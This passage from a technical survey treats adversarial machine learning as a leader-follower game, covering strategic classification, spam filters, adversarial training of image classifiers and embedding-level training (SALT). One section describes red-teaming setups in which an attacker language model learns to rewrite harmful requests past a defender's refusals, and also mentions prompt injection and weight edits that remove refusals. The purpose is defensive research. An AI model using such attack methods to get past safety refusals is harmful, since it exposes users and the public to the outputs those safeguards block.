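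Loan applicants have the same reason as spammers to adapt to a decision rule. Researchers call this setting strategic classification and usually model it as a Stackelberg game led by the decision-maker. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider a firm that trains a classifier to withstand applicants who know its rule, but then keeps the rule secret. Applicants estimate the rule from other people's outcomes and adapt to their estimate. The "price of opacity" is the firm's error rate under secrecy minus its error rate if it had published the rule.

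Suppose applicants are qualified if their initial score is at least 0, and each will pay up to 2 for approval. Raising a score by 1 costs 1. If the firm sets the threshold at 2 and everyone knows it, only qualified applicants will reach it, so the firm makes no errors.

Now suppose that applicants think the threshold is 1.9. Those with scores between 0 and 1.9 raise them to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 see no need to do anything. The firm rejects them all, which is 48 percent of the population if scores follow a standard normal distribution. If applicants instead think the threshold is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the firm wrongly rejects 4 percent of the population.

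Ghalme and colleagues simulated a population like this, in which each applicant learned the rule using between 4 and 4,096 examples. The price of opacity was about 0.5 with very few examples and leveled off at about 0.3 after roughly 100, although the applicants' estimates were already very accurate by then. The asymmetry in the example probably helps explain this, because even a tiny underestimate of the threshold leads to rejection.

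The experiments also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Keeping the firm's rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when they had 4,096. Applicants with few contacts on the site would have few examples, so secrecy would harm them most. With very small samples, the firm rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have approved under a public rule.

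Secrecy affects only people who would win approval if they knew the rule and who miss it because they don't. Let $Q$ be the share of the population that is in this group and qualified, and $U$ the share that is in it and unqualified. Secrecy turns correct approvals of the first kind into errors and corrects mistaken approvals of the second kind, so the price of opacity is $Q - U$. The firm would wrongly approve everyone in $U$ under a public rule, so $U$ can't exceed the public rule's error rate, $e$. Therefore

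$$Q - U = (Q+U) - 2U \;\ge\; (Q+U) - 2e .$$

The price is certain to be positive if the affected group makes up more than twice the error rate of the public rule.

Mail providers may still have good reason to keep their filters secret. If most of the senders in the affected group are spammers, secrecy helps the provider, and Ghalme and colleagues found cases where the price of opacity is negative. The result also depends on applicants trusting their estimates completely. In the example, those who believed the threshold was 1.9 could aim for 2.1 to be safe, which would reduce wrongful rejections from 48 to 4 percent.

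The firm has difficulty because it doesn't know what applicants believe. Ghalme and colleagues show that if it can predict their beliefs, it can again learn a classifier with the usual kind of guarantee, that its error approaches the best achievable as the training set grows.

### Adversaries who make mistakes

Economists often model imperfect optimization with a quantal response, in which a player usually chooses cheap actions but sometimes chooses dearer ones. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, use this model for the follower. In the notation of the one-feature game, the adversary draws the changed feature from a distribution with density proportional to

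$$e^{-\beta A(w,\hat x)} .$$

If $\beta$ is zero, the adversary ignores the model. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary's choice approaches the best response.

The adversary's cost in the one-feature game is quadratic, so its choices follow a normal distribution centered on the best response, provided the feature can take any value. Its random mistakes add $w^2/\big(2\beta(1+w^2)\big)$ to the learner's expected cost. This term acts as an extra penalty on the weight and lowers the best commitment from 0.78 to 0.75 when $\beta = 10$ and to 0.57 when $\beta = 1$. The mistakes do little harm to the Stackelberg solution here, since even with $\beta = 1$, a learner who stays at 0.78 has an expected cost of only 0.515 instead of 0.480.

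Systematic mistakes may matter more. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bases its model on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. People in the model care more about losses than about equal gains, give too much weight to small probabilities, and judge outcomes against a rough idea of their current position. They don't see the classifier, and they estimate their chances of acceptance from past outcomes.

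Loss aversion can change which filter is best for the learner. In the filter game, the spammer whose rewriting cost is 1 gets two more messages past the strict filter by rewriting, so a rational spammer rewrites. Lv and colleagues by default count a loss 2.25 times as heavily as a gain. A spammer who weighted the rewriting cost that heavily would send plain messages instead. A learner who expected a rational spammer would install the lenient filter and lose 6, when it would have lost only 5 with the strict filter.

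Lv and colleagues distinguish two ways a classifier built for rational opponents can fail. Over-defense means guarding against changes nobody makes. For example, a filter designed for every score to fall by half a point may lower its threshold from 0 to −0.5. If senders don't rewrite their mail, the filter blocks legitimate messages with scores between those values. Under-defense occurs when people change their data more than the classifier allows for, perhaps because they fear rejection or overrate a small chance of success.

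The experiments tested classifiers on five real datasets and a synthetic one, with simulated agents. The table gives accuracy on the spam data in percent. In the mixed group, 20 percent of the agents were rational.

| Classifier designed for | Rational agents | Biased agents | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agents | 83.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 |
| Biased agents | 82.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 |

On these data, wrongly assuming that agents are rational loses about 11 points, while wrongly assuming that they are biased loses only 1. The second mistake lost about 3 points on Adult, a set of census records. The simulated agents had the kinds of bias that the second classifier was designed for, so the test shows how much a correct model of the biases can help, but not whether real people have those biases in the assumed strength. Loan applicants seem more likely to have them than professional spammers,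 who can measure how many messages arrive.

Lv and colleagues propose estimating the strength of the biases from pairs of original and changed data. Spam filter operators rarely have such pairs, because they see only the message the spammer sends.

### Learning the response by experiment

A learner who doesn't know the adversary's costs can estimate them by deploying a model and observing the response. In the one-feature game, the adversary's best response to a weight $w$ is $\hat x = \gamma/(\gamma+w^2)$. If the learner uses a weight of 0.78 and an exactly optimizing adversary cuts the feature from 1 to 0.622, the learner can infer that $\gamma = 1$. The learner would learn nothing from a weight of 0, because the adversary would leave the feature alone whatever $\gamma$ was.

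Some models therefore reveal more than others, though the learner may also do worse while using them. In Chen and colleagues' method, the leader chooses its actions by their Fisher information, which measures how much an observation is expected to reveal about an unknown quantity. A second version weighs this information against the leader's cost function. They prove that the leader's estimates converge to the true values and that, with quadratic cost functions, its choices approach the Stackelberg equilibrium.

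Their follower responds to each action separately and never tries to mislead the leader. A spammer who knew the provider was running such experiments might temporarily rewrite more or less than was profitable, to give a false impression of their costs.

The learner may only need to find out how the data respond to its model, not anyone's costs. Performative prediction takes this approach. It studies models whose deployment changes the data they predict, with or without deliberate manipulation. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's problems by how much the learner knows about the response. A learner who can simulate the response accurately can search for the best model without deploying any.

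A learner who only retrains on the latest data will typically end up, if the process settles, with a model that best fits the data that model produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such a model stable, as opposed to optimal. In the one-feature game, the Nash weight is stable and the Stackelberg weight is optimal. The learner can confirm that a model is stable from the data it produces, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how the data would change under every other model.

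### Who updates faster

How often each side updates can determine who in effect leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter that stays in place for months. Spammers have time to find their best response to it, so the learner leads. If the provider instead retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a spammer's results depend on how the filter is retrained in response to its new messages, so the spammers lead even though they never announce a move.

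Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads, if the two sides' speeds differ enough and further conditions hold. Neither side needs to know the other's costs. The adversary doesn't have to respond perfectly at every step, as long as its average cost approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight.

In some games both sides prefer the adversary to lead. One example is a linear regression in which people want high predictions and can shift their features by up to $B$ without penalty. The results below are for one feature, a true weight of 1, no noise and $B = 2$.

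| Who leads | Shift in the feature | Learner's weight | Learner's loss | Gain in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| People being predicted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the learner leads, people use their full allowance, since shifting the feature carries no penalty. When people lead, they stop at 1, because the learner would respond to a larger shift by lowering the weight so far that their predictions would fall. Zrnic and colleagues show that, in a similar game with logistic regression, neither side ever does worse when the people lead, and sometimes both do better.

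The earlier one-feature game had the opposite result, with both players doing best when the learner led. In both games, the learner relies less on a feature that the other side has manipulated heavily. This hurts people who want a high prediction, so they manipulate less when they lead. The adversary in the one-feature game wants a prediction of 0 and benefits when the learner relies less on the feature, so it manipulates slightly more when it leads. A provider deciding how often to retrain would need to know which case applies.

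Fast retraining makes the adversary the leader only if the adversary learns to anticipate the retraining. When the learner in the one-feature game retrained after every attack, the adversary responded only to the current weight, and play settled at the Nash equilibrium.

A learner who wants to lead without knowing the adversary's costs may need to deploy many versions of its model. In the method of Zrnic and colleagues, the learner tries small random changes to its model and moves in directions that lower its loss. Their bound on the learner's average excess loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of deployments, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many deployments. Their simulations ran for 50,000 rounds, which is more than 950 years for a provider that changes its filter once a week.

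## Adversarial training of neural networks as a leader-follower game

Adversarial training applies worst-case learning to neural networks, mostly image classifiers. It trains them on images altered to do the most damage within a fixed limit. The attacker may change every pixel slightly. If color values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255 per value, about 3 percent, which people rarely notice.

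Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the learner's problem as

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(w,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label and $\delta$ the attacker's change, whose largest entry may not exceed $\varepsilon$. Training the spam filters against the worst deletion of words was a problem of the same form. The learner could compute that deletion exactly, but nobody has an efficient way to compute the worst $\delta$ exactly for a large network.

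Mądry and colleagues approximate the adversary's best response with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random permitted change, then repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. After a fixed number of steps, the learner updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary training data, and the attack starts again on the updated network.

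Against the strongest attacks tested, their networks correctly classified more than 89 percent of handwritten digits from MNIST and 46 percent of small color photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Adversarial training is still widely considered one of the most effective defenses, according to *S2O* (2026).

### The order of moves

The attacker in this formula chooses $\delta$ for a network it already knows, so the network is the leader and the attacker is the follower. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, point out that most earlier work on such problems looked for Nash equilibria, which belong to simultaneous games. The training algorithm alternates between the two players only to compute the leader's choice. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and the attacker can still respond to them.

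The order of moves can affect the learner's loss here, since a network's loss is generally not convex in its weights and the game may have no Nash equilibrium. One of Jin and colleagues' examples, rewritten with a single weight $w$ and a single change $\delta$, has the loss

$$L(w,\delta) = -w^2 + 5w\delta - \delta^2 .$$

Suppose the learner chooses $w$ between −1 and 1 to minimize the loss $-w^2 + 5w\delta - \delta^2$, and the attacker chooses $\delta$ between −3 and 3 to maximize it. If the learner moves first, the attacker's best response is $\delta = 2.5w$, which makes the loss $5.25w^2$. The learner therefore chooses $w = 0$, and the loss is 0. If the attacker moves first, the learner's best response is $w = 1$ or $w = -1$, so the attacker chooses $\delta = 0$ and the loss is −1. Moving first thus raises the learner's loss from −1 to 0.

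The leader's solution, $w = \delta = 0$, is not a Nash equilibrium. With $\delta$ fixed at 0, the loss is $-w^2$, so the learner could lower it by choosing any nonzero $w$. The learner stays at 0 only because the attacker would respond to any change in $w$.

### Local minimax points

Finding the best network against the best attack is NP-hard in general, so in practice a learner has to settle for a local solution. Jin and colleagues define one that respects the order of moves. A pair $(w^*, \delta^*)$ is a local minimax point if $\delta^*$ is a local maximum for the attacker and, for every small enough radius $r$, $w^*$ is a local minimum of

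$$g_r(w) = \max_{\lVert\delta-\delta^*\rVert\le r} L(w,\delta).$$

The attacker may adjust its change a little after seeing the network, and the learner takes this into account. If the attacker's loss curves strictly downward at $\delta^*$, the second derivatives at a local minimax point must satisfy

$$L_{ww} - L_{w\delta}\,L_{\delta\delta}^{-1}\,L_{\delta w} \succeq 0 ,$$

which means that the matrix on the left is positive semidefinite. A Nash equilibrium requires this of $L_{ww}$ alone. In the example $L_{ww} = -2$, so the point fails the Nash test, but the full expression is $-2 + 25/2 = 10.5$ and it passes the other one. The second term comes from the attacker's reaction.

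If both players repeatedly take small steps along their own gradients, whether they reach this point depends on their relative step sizes. In the example, the pair spirals in to $(0,0)$ if the attacker's steps are larger than the learner's, and away from it if they are smaller. More generally, Jin and colleagues prove that as the attacker's steps become ever larger relative to the learner's, the stable end points of this process are exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. This fits the earlier finding that the side that updates more slowly becomes the leader. In PGD training, the attacker also updates faster than the learner, usually taking several steps for each update of the weights.

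The definition has a gap, because even the leader's best choice overall may not be a local minimax point. Jin and colleagues show this with the loss

$$L(w,\delta) = 0.2\,w\delta - \cos\delta .$$

Let $w$ range from −1 to 1 again and $\delta$ from −4 to 4. The best weight is 0, where the attacks $\delta = \pi$ and $\delta = -\pi$ both give a loss of 1. Any other weight makes one of the two attacks more damaging. An attacker that only climbs uphill from $\pi$ never reaches the attack near $-\pi$. Training against it drives the weight to −1, where the loss appears to be 0.39, but the best attack raises it to 1.65.

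Mądry and colleagues looked for such missed attacks by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that isolated, much stronger attacks could still exist, but their tests suggest that gradient-based attacks would rarely find them.

A network trained against a weak attack can learn to resist that particular follower and still fail against a stronger one. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 network against an attack that takes a single large gradient step. By the end of training, the network classified 94 percent of images correctly under that attack, compared with 75 percent of unaltered images. Under a stronger attack called APGD, its accuracy was 0.

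### Existence of an equilibrium

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that the leader-follower game has an equilibrium under fairly mild conditions. They assume that the network has a fixed structure, every weight lies between $-E$ and $E$, the attacker's changes stay within the limit, and the loss is continuous. The worst-case loss then varies continuously with the weights, so it has a minimum on the closed and bounded set of allowed weights.

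The bound on the weights is necessary. If a network classifies every attacked training image correctly, multiplying its output weights by ever larger numbers keeps lowering the usual loss toward zero without reaching it, so no best network exists. With the bound, an equilibrium exists, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach it.

Gao and colleagues also compare three ways of playing the game on a finite set of images. The learner's loss is highest when it moves first, lowest when the attacker moves first, and in between when both move simultaneously and may randomize, though some of the three losses can be equal. Setting the free parameter in their example to 0.5 gives the learner the following losses.

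| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Network 2 | −1 | 0 |

If the learner commits to either network, its loss is 0, because the attacker picks the matching attack. If the attacker commits first, it picks attack 2 and the learner's loss is −0.5. If the learner uses network 1 for a random two thirds of images and network 2 for the rest, without revealing which network it uses for each image, its average loss is −1/3 whatever the attacker does. Gao and colleagues leave practical methods for such randomization to future work.

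They make a stronger claim about adversarial accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted attack. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. According to their Theorem 4.4, if the game uses this loss, the equilibrium network has the highest adversarial accuracy of all networks with the same structure.

This doesn't follow, because a network with the lowest average loss can still misclassify examples. Suppose a network without hidden layers puts a number $x$ in class A if $wx+b$ is positive and in class B otherwise, with $w$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. Three examples of class A lie at 1 and one of class B lies at 0.2, and the attacker can shift each by 0.1. The average margin loss is lowest at $w = b = 1$, where it is −1.1, but this network puts everything in class A, including the class B example. With $w = 1$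 and $b = -0.5$, the network classifies all four correctly under every permitted attack, although its average loss is only −0.35. The existence theorem still holds, since it concerns the loss and not the number of errors.

### When a higher loss does not mean more errors

Robey and colleagues find a similar mismatch on the attacker's side. Both players' real objective in adversarial training is the number of classification errors, but an error count jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope to follow. Researchers therefore give both players a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

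This works for the learner because the loss, suitably scaled, is never below the error count, so minimizing it limits the errors. Raising the loss, however, does not guarantee the attacker more errors. Suppose an attacker can choose between two altered images in a problem with ten classes. For the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and no other class more than 0.10. For the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first image and 0.71 for the second. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the first image, even though the network classifies it correctly and misclassifies the second.

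This can't happen with only two classes, as in spam filtering, because the correct class's probability alone determines whether the answer is right. The image with the highest cross-entropy is therefore also the one closest to being misclassified or, if any already are, the one misclassified by the largest margin.

The solution that Robey and colleagues propose is to give the players different objectives. Let $f_j(w,x)$ be the score that the network gives class $j$. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy, written $\ell$, but the attacker maximizes the lead of the best wrong class:

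$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(w,x+\delta^*),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big[f_j(w,x+\delta)-f_y(w,x+\delta)\big].$$

The attacker has found an error if the highest achievable lead is positive, while a negative value means that no permitted change causes one. The game as written is no longer zero-sum, but the players' underlying aims are still exact opposites, unlike those in the spam game.

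The BETA attack runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the change to the image that raises a wrong class's score furthest above the correct class's score. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image. In BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT), the learner then takes a gradient step on the altered image.

The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on separate validation images during training, and "last" is the version at the end. MART is an established variant of adversarial training.

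| Training method | Unaltered images, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8 | 48.4 | 41.6 | 45.0 | 42.9 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

With the same number of attack steps, the new objective hardly changes robustness if the learner stops at the best version of the network, but it helps if training continues. By the end, the PGD-trained network loses more than 6 points against the 40-step attack, a decline known as robust overfitting, while BETA-AT loses almost nothing. Robey and colleagues say that BETA-AT eliminates the problem, though a version with only five attack steps still loses 1.4 points. At the end of training, 10-step BETA-AT leads PGD training by 5.6 points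 under 40-step PGD but by only 1.5 under APGD.

Used purely as an attack, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on nine published networks. This is good evidence that the attacker's new objective works, but an existing attack, APGD-T, did at least as well on all nine with the same number of steps. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), still describes BETA-AT's robustness as competitive, and these figures do not support a stronger claim.

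### Language models and learned attackers

An attacker can't change words by small numerical amounts, so researchers who adversarially train language models often use a second language model as the attacker. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to get past the first model's refusals. Both models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a judge scores highly.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, set this up as a sequential game, but with the attacker first. The attacker sends a prompt $p$ and the defender sees it before choosing a reply $z$. Writing $\pi_A$ and $\pi_D$ for the two strategies and $r_A$ and $r_D$ for the rewards, the equilibrium requires

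$$\pi_D^*(\cdot\mid p)\in\arg\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\,r_D(p,z)\ \text{ for every } p, \qquad \pi_A^*\in\arg\max_{\pi_A}\;\mathbb{E}\,r_A(p,z),$$

where the replies in the attacker's problem come from $\pi_D^*$. Wen and colleagues prove that if the defender always has a safe reply available, such as a refusal, it never gives an unsafe one in equilibrium. The proof is short: a defender that sometimes gave an unsafe reply could raise its reward by refusing instead. The theorem therefore says little about a trained model, which may not have found the best reply to every prompt.

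An earlier system, Self-RedTeam, has one model play both roles in a zero-sum game. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) derives a safety guarantee from the game's Nash equilibrium and reports that the trained models are more robust on 14 safety benchmarks. Wen and colleagues object that the Nash guarantee covers only the average reward, so a model could still occasionally give an unsafe reply.

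In MAGIC, the attacker first learns 20 rewriting strategies from examples, because an ordinary model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests. The attacker and defender then take turns training, each for a number of steps while the other stays fixed. The defender earns rewards for safe replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a term for correct formatting. Wen and colleagues report better defense in single-turn and multi-turn tests without a loss of helpfulness. By default, Qwen3Guard both supplied the training rewards and judged safety in the tests, so the defender may partly have learned that judge's preferences. Wen and colleagues also compared Qwen3Guard's judgments with GPT-4o's.

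Zero-sum rewards can go wrong because an attacker who receives the opposite of the defender's reward can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out this problem in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make the defender confuse the two. They train both models together and report that the defender is more helpful and achieves state-of-the-art safety on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) keeps opposing rewards for harmful requests but adds harmless requests that the defender must answer, which stops it from refusing everything.

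Paulus and colleagues describe their solution as a unique Nash equilibrium. Their argument, like the theorem in *MAGIC*, treats the reply to each prompt as a separate choice, so the defender's best reply never depends on which prompts the attacker prefers. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and a change that improves one reply can worsen another. Its developer also fixes those weights before attackers write their prompts. When choosing weights, the developer is therefore the leader and has to consider which weaknesses attackers will look for.

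Two papers on language models make the defender the leader, though neither uses adversarial training against a learned attacker in the sense used here. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), the defender commits to a reply in each round of a conversation, and the attacker sees it before writing the next prompt. A reply that redirects the user may look safe but still help the attacker write that prompt.

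*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) considers models whose weights are public. The defender edits the weights, and the attacker then edits them again to remove the model's refusals. The attacker's payoff is higher when the model complies with harmful requests, and lower when the attack takes more resources or leaves the model too incompetent to be useful. The defender looks for a pessimistic solution, which assumes that if several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one that is worst for the defender. The attacker chooses among known editing methods and changes the model instead of its inputs.

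*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two language models in an explicit Stackelberg game, with a payoff based on disagreement among five models of human preferences. The follower sees the leader's response and learns 2.5 times as fast. Its faster learning is the same technique as the larger attack steps in Jin and colleagues' analysis, but neither model is trained to break the other's safeguards.

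*DACE* (2026), which builds on MAGIC's game, reports that a learned attacker tends to settle on a few successful tricks during training, while the defender forgets how to resist older ones. Dalvi and colleagues saw this problem with spam filters in 2004. *DACE* rewards the attacker for variety and mixes old attacks back into the defender's training.

The resources required are another obstacle. *SecPO* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It considers attacking the latest version of the model at every training step. A learned attacker would have to keep training alongside the defender, which the paper calls almost infeasible outside the leading AI companies. Searching for attacks with gradients is also difficult because text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed gradually like pixel values.

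## Training by differentiating through the attacker's steps

In ordinary adversarial training, the learner treats each attacked image as fixed data, although the attack would change if the weights did. Write $\delta(w)$ for the change that the attack makes to an input when the weights are $w$. As in the earlier comparison with the simultaneous game, the derivative of the learner's loss has two parts:

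$$\frac{d}{dw}L\big(w,\delta(w)\big) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta}{dw}.$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the direct term, $\partial L/\partial w$, and leaves out the interaction term. The least-squares solvers account for it automatically because they substitute a formula for the adversary's best response. Nobody has such a formula for a deep network, but an attack like PGD is a short sequence of known calculations, so the learner can differentiate through the attack's steps as part of the model's computation, which is called unrolling.

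### An attack on word embeddings

*Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies unrolling to language models in a method called SALT. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding, which an attacker can change gradually. SALT's attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the embeddings of a whole sentence to try to alter the model's output as much as possible. The learner minimizes its usual loss plus a multiple of $\ell(w,\delta)$, which measures how much the outputs for the original and altered sentences differ.

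The attack starts from random noise, because $\ell$ is flat at $\delta = 0$ and a gradient step from there would go nowhere. It then takes $K$ steps uphill with step size $\eta$, and cuts back any change that exceeds a limit on its length. As long as the change stays within the limit, each step is

$$\delta_k = \delta_{k-1} + \eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\delta}(w,\delta_{k-1}),$$

and differentiating it with respect to the weights gives

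$$\frac{d\delta_k}{dw} = (I+\eta H)\,\frac{d\delta_{k-1}}{dw} + \eta\,\frac{\partial^2\ell}{\partial\delta\,\partial w}.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ with respect to $\delta$. The last term is the direct effect of the weights on this step. The term before it carries forward their effect on earlier steps. The initial noise $\delta_0$ doesn't depend on the weights, so $d\delta_0/dw = 0$.

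These matrices are too large to write out. With 512 numbers per word, a 25-word sentence has 12,800 embedding values, so $H$ alone would have 164 million entries. But the learner needs only the product of the matrices with a vector $v$, which it can approximate by computing the gradient at $\delta + hv$ and $\delta - hv$ for a small $h$ and dividing the difference by $2h$. The calculation starts at the last step with $v = \partial\ell/\partial\delta$ and works backwards.

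Each product takes two backward passes through the network, and Zuo and colleagues consider the added computation insignificant. For a one-step attack, the adversarial part of the loss needs about four backward passes instead of two. Unrolling many steps also takes more memory, since the software normally has to keep every intermediate result. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) had already compared the time and memory requirements of two gradient methods for such games.

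### Better translations of unaltered sentences

SALT is designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to resist attackers. Zuo and colleagues tested it on four translation tasks, using one attack step. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a human reference on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Training sentence pairs | Plain model | Best earlier adversarial method | SALT |
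|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 30.3 | 31.6 | 32.8 |
| German to English | 161,000 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French to English | 224,000 | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |

SALT's gain over the plain model shrinks from 2.5 points on the smallest training set to 1.2 on the largest. This suggests that SALT mainly prevents overfitting, as the game-based spam filters of 2011 may also have done.

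On GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks, a BERT model trained with SALT and two attack steps averaged 84.5. The same model averaged 81.5 with ordinary training and 83.8 with SMART, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. These averages use the best development-set result for each task, and Zuo and colleagues also used the development set to decide when to stop training. On one small task, SALT's 1.7-point lead over SMART amounts to about five of 276 examples. On the separate test set, SALT averaged 82.0, compared with 81.2 for FreeLB, another adversarial method, and 80.0 for ordinary training.

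These tests all use unaltered sentences. The only robustness test used Adversarial NLI, a set of three-choice logic questions that people wrote to fool language models. SALT answered 49.3 percent of the development questions correctly, compared with 47.8 percent for SMART and 46.8 percent for plain BERT. The improvement is modest, and the question writers weren't reacting to SALT.

The attacker in the translation experiments was also very weak. For English to Vietnamese, the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001 per embedding value, and the attacker's learning rate was 0.00001. With Adam, one of the two optimizers tried for the attacker, the first step normally moves each value by about the learning rate, so the attack would change the noise by only about a tenth. For a 25-word sentence, the noise and the attack together would have a length of about 0.011, far below the limit of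 0.1. With the German-to-English settings, the perturbation would also stay well below the limit. This may be why SALT's German-to-English score hardly depended on the limit, while SMART's fell as the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.5.

Zuo and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps on the German-to-English task. The score hardly changed, and they recommend one or two steps. The interaction term's contribution to the results is harder to determine. SMART leaves the term out, but it also limits how far the model moves in each update, which their method does not, so comparing the two methods doesn't isolate the term's effect.

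### Why the term disappears for an exact attacker

SALT's attacker maximizes the same quantity $\ell$ that the learner is trained to keep small. If such an attack reached its exact maximum, the interaction term would be zero. When the attack has no limit, this is because the interaction term is a multiple of the slope $\partial\ell/\partial\delta$, which is zero at a maximum.

The interaction term is also zero when the attacker's changes are limited. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255. At the worst attack, the loss has zero slope in any pixel changed by less than the limit, so that pixel contributes nothing to the term. A pixel at the limit may have a nonzero slope, but it normally stays at the limit when the weights change slightly, so its $d\delta/dw$ is zero and it contributes nothing either.

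Economists call this result the envelope theorem. By Danskin's theorem, the version for min-max problems, the derivative of the worst-case loss is the direct term at the worst attack if that attack is unique. Ties can create a corner in the worst-case loss, as in the earlier example with equally damaging attacks at $\pi$ and $-\pi$.

Zuo and colleagues describe ordinary adversarial training as a game in which neither player knows the other's strategy. Their method, SALT, gives the learner priority by adding the interaction term to its gradient. But with an exact attack, the direct term is already the leader's full gradient. SALT's extra term arises because its attack stops after one or two steps, so the learner acts as leader against that unfinished attack.

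The effect is easy to calculate when both players use the loss

$$L(w,\delta) = w\delta - \tfrac12\delta^2 ,$$

which the attacker maximizes from $\delta = 0$ with step size 0.5. The slope in $\delta$ is $w-\delta$, so each step covers half the remaining distance to the best attack, $\delta = w$. After $K$ steps, $\delta_K = (1-2^{-K})w$. The direct term is $\delta_K$, and the interaction term is the remaining slope times the derivative of the attack:

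$$2^{-K}w\,\big(1-2^{-K}\big).$$

| Attack steps | Direct term | Interaction term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5w | 0.25w | 0.75w |
| 2 | 0.75w | 0.1875w | 0.9375w |
| 5 | 0.969w | 0.030w | 0.999w |
| Exact attack | w | 0 | w |

The total is also closer than the direct term to the exact derivative, $w$. After five steps, the direct term is off by 3 percent and the total by 0.1 percent. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, find that the error with unrolling is generally close to the square of the error without it, though this depends on how well the derivative of the attack converges. In the example it is exactly the square, $4^{-K}$ with unrolling and $2^{-K}$ without. So unrolling can also help a learner who wants to prepare for the strongest attack but lacks the computing power to find it.

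The size of the interaction term also depends on the step size. After one step of size $\eta$, the term is $\eta(1-\eta)w$. With $\eta = 1$, the first step reaches the best attack and the term is zero. With $\eta = 1.5$, the attack overshoots and the term is $-0.75w$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the term is $0.09w$ after the first step, grows until about the seventh, and then shrinks. A very slow attack like the one in the translation experiments could therefore have an interaction term that grows over its first few steps.

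### Attackers with costs of their own

The envelope argument fails when the players' losses depend differently on the attack $\delta$, because at the attacker's best response the gradient with respect to $\delta$ is zero for the attacker's loss but not for the learner's.

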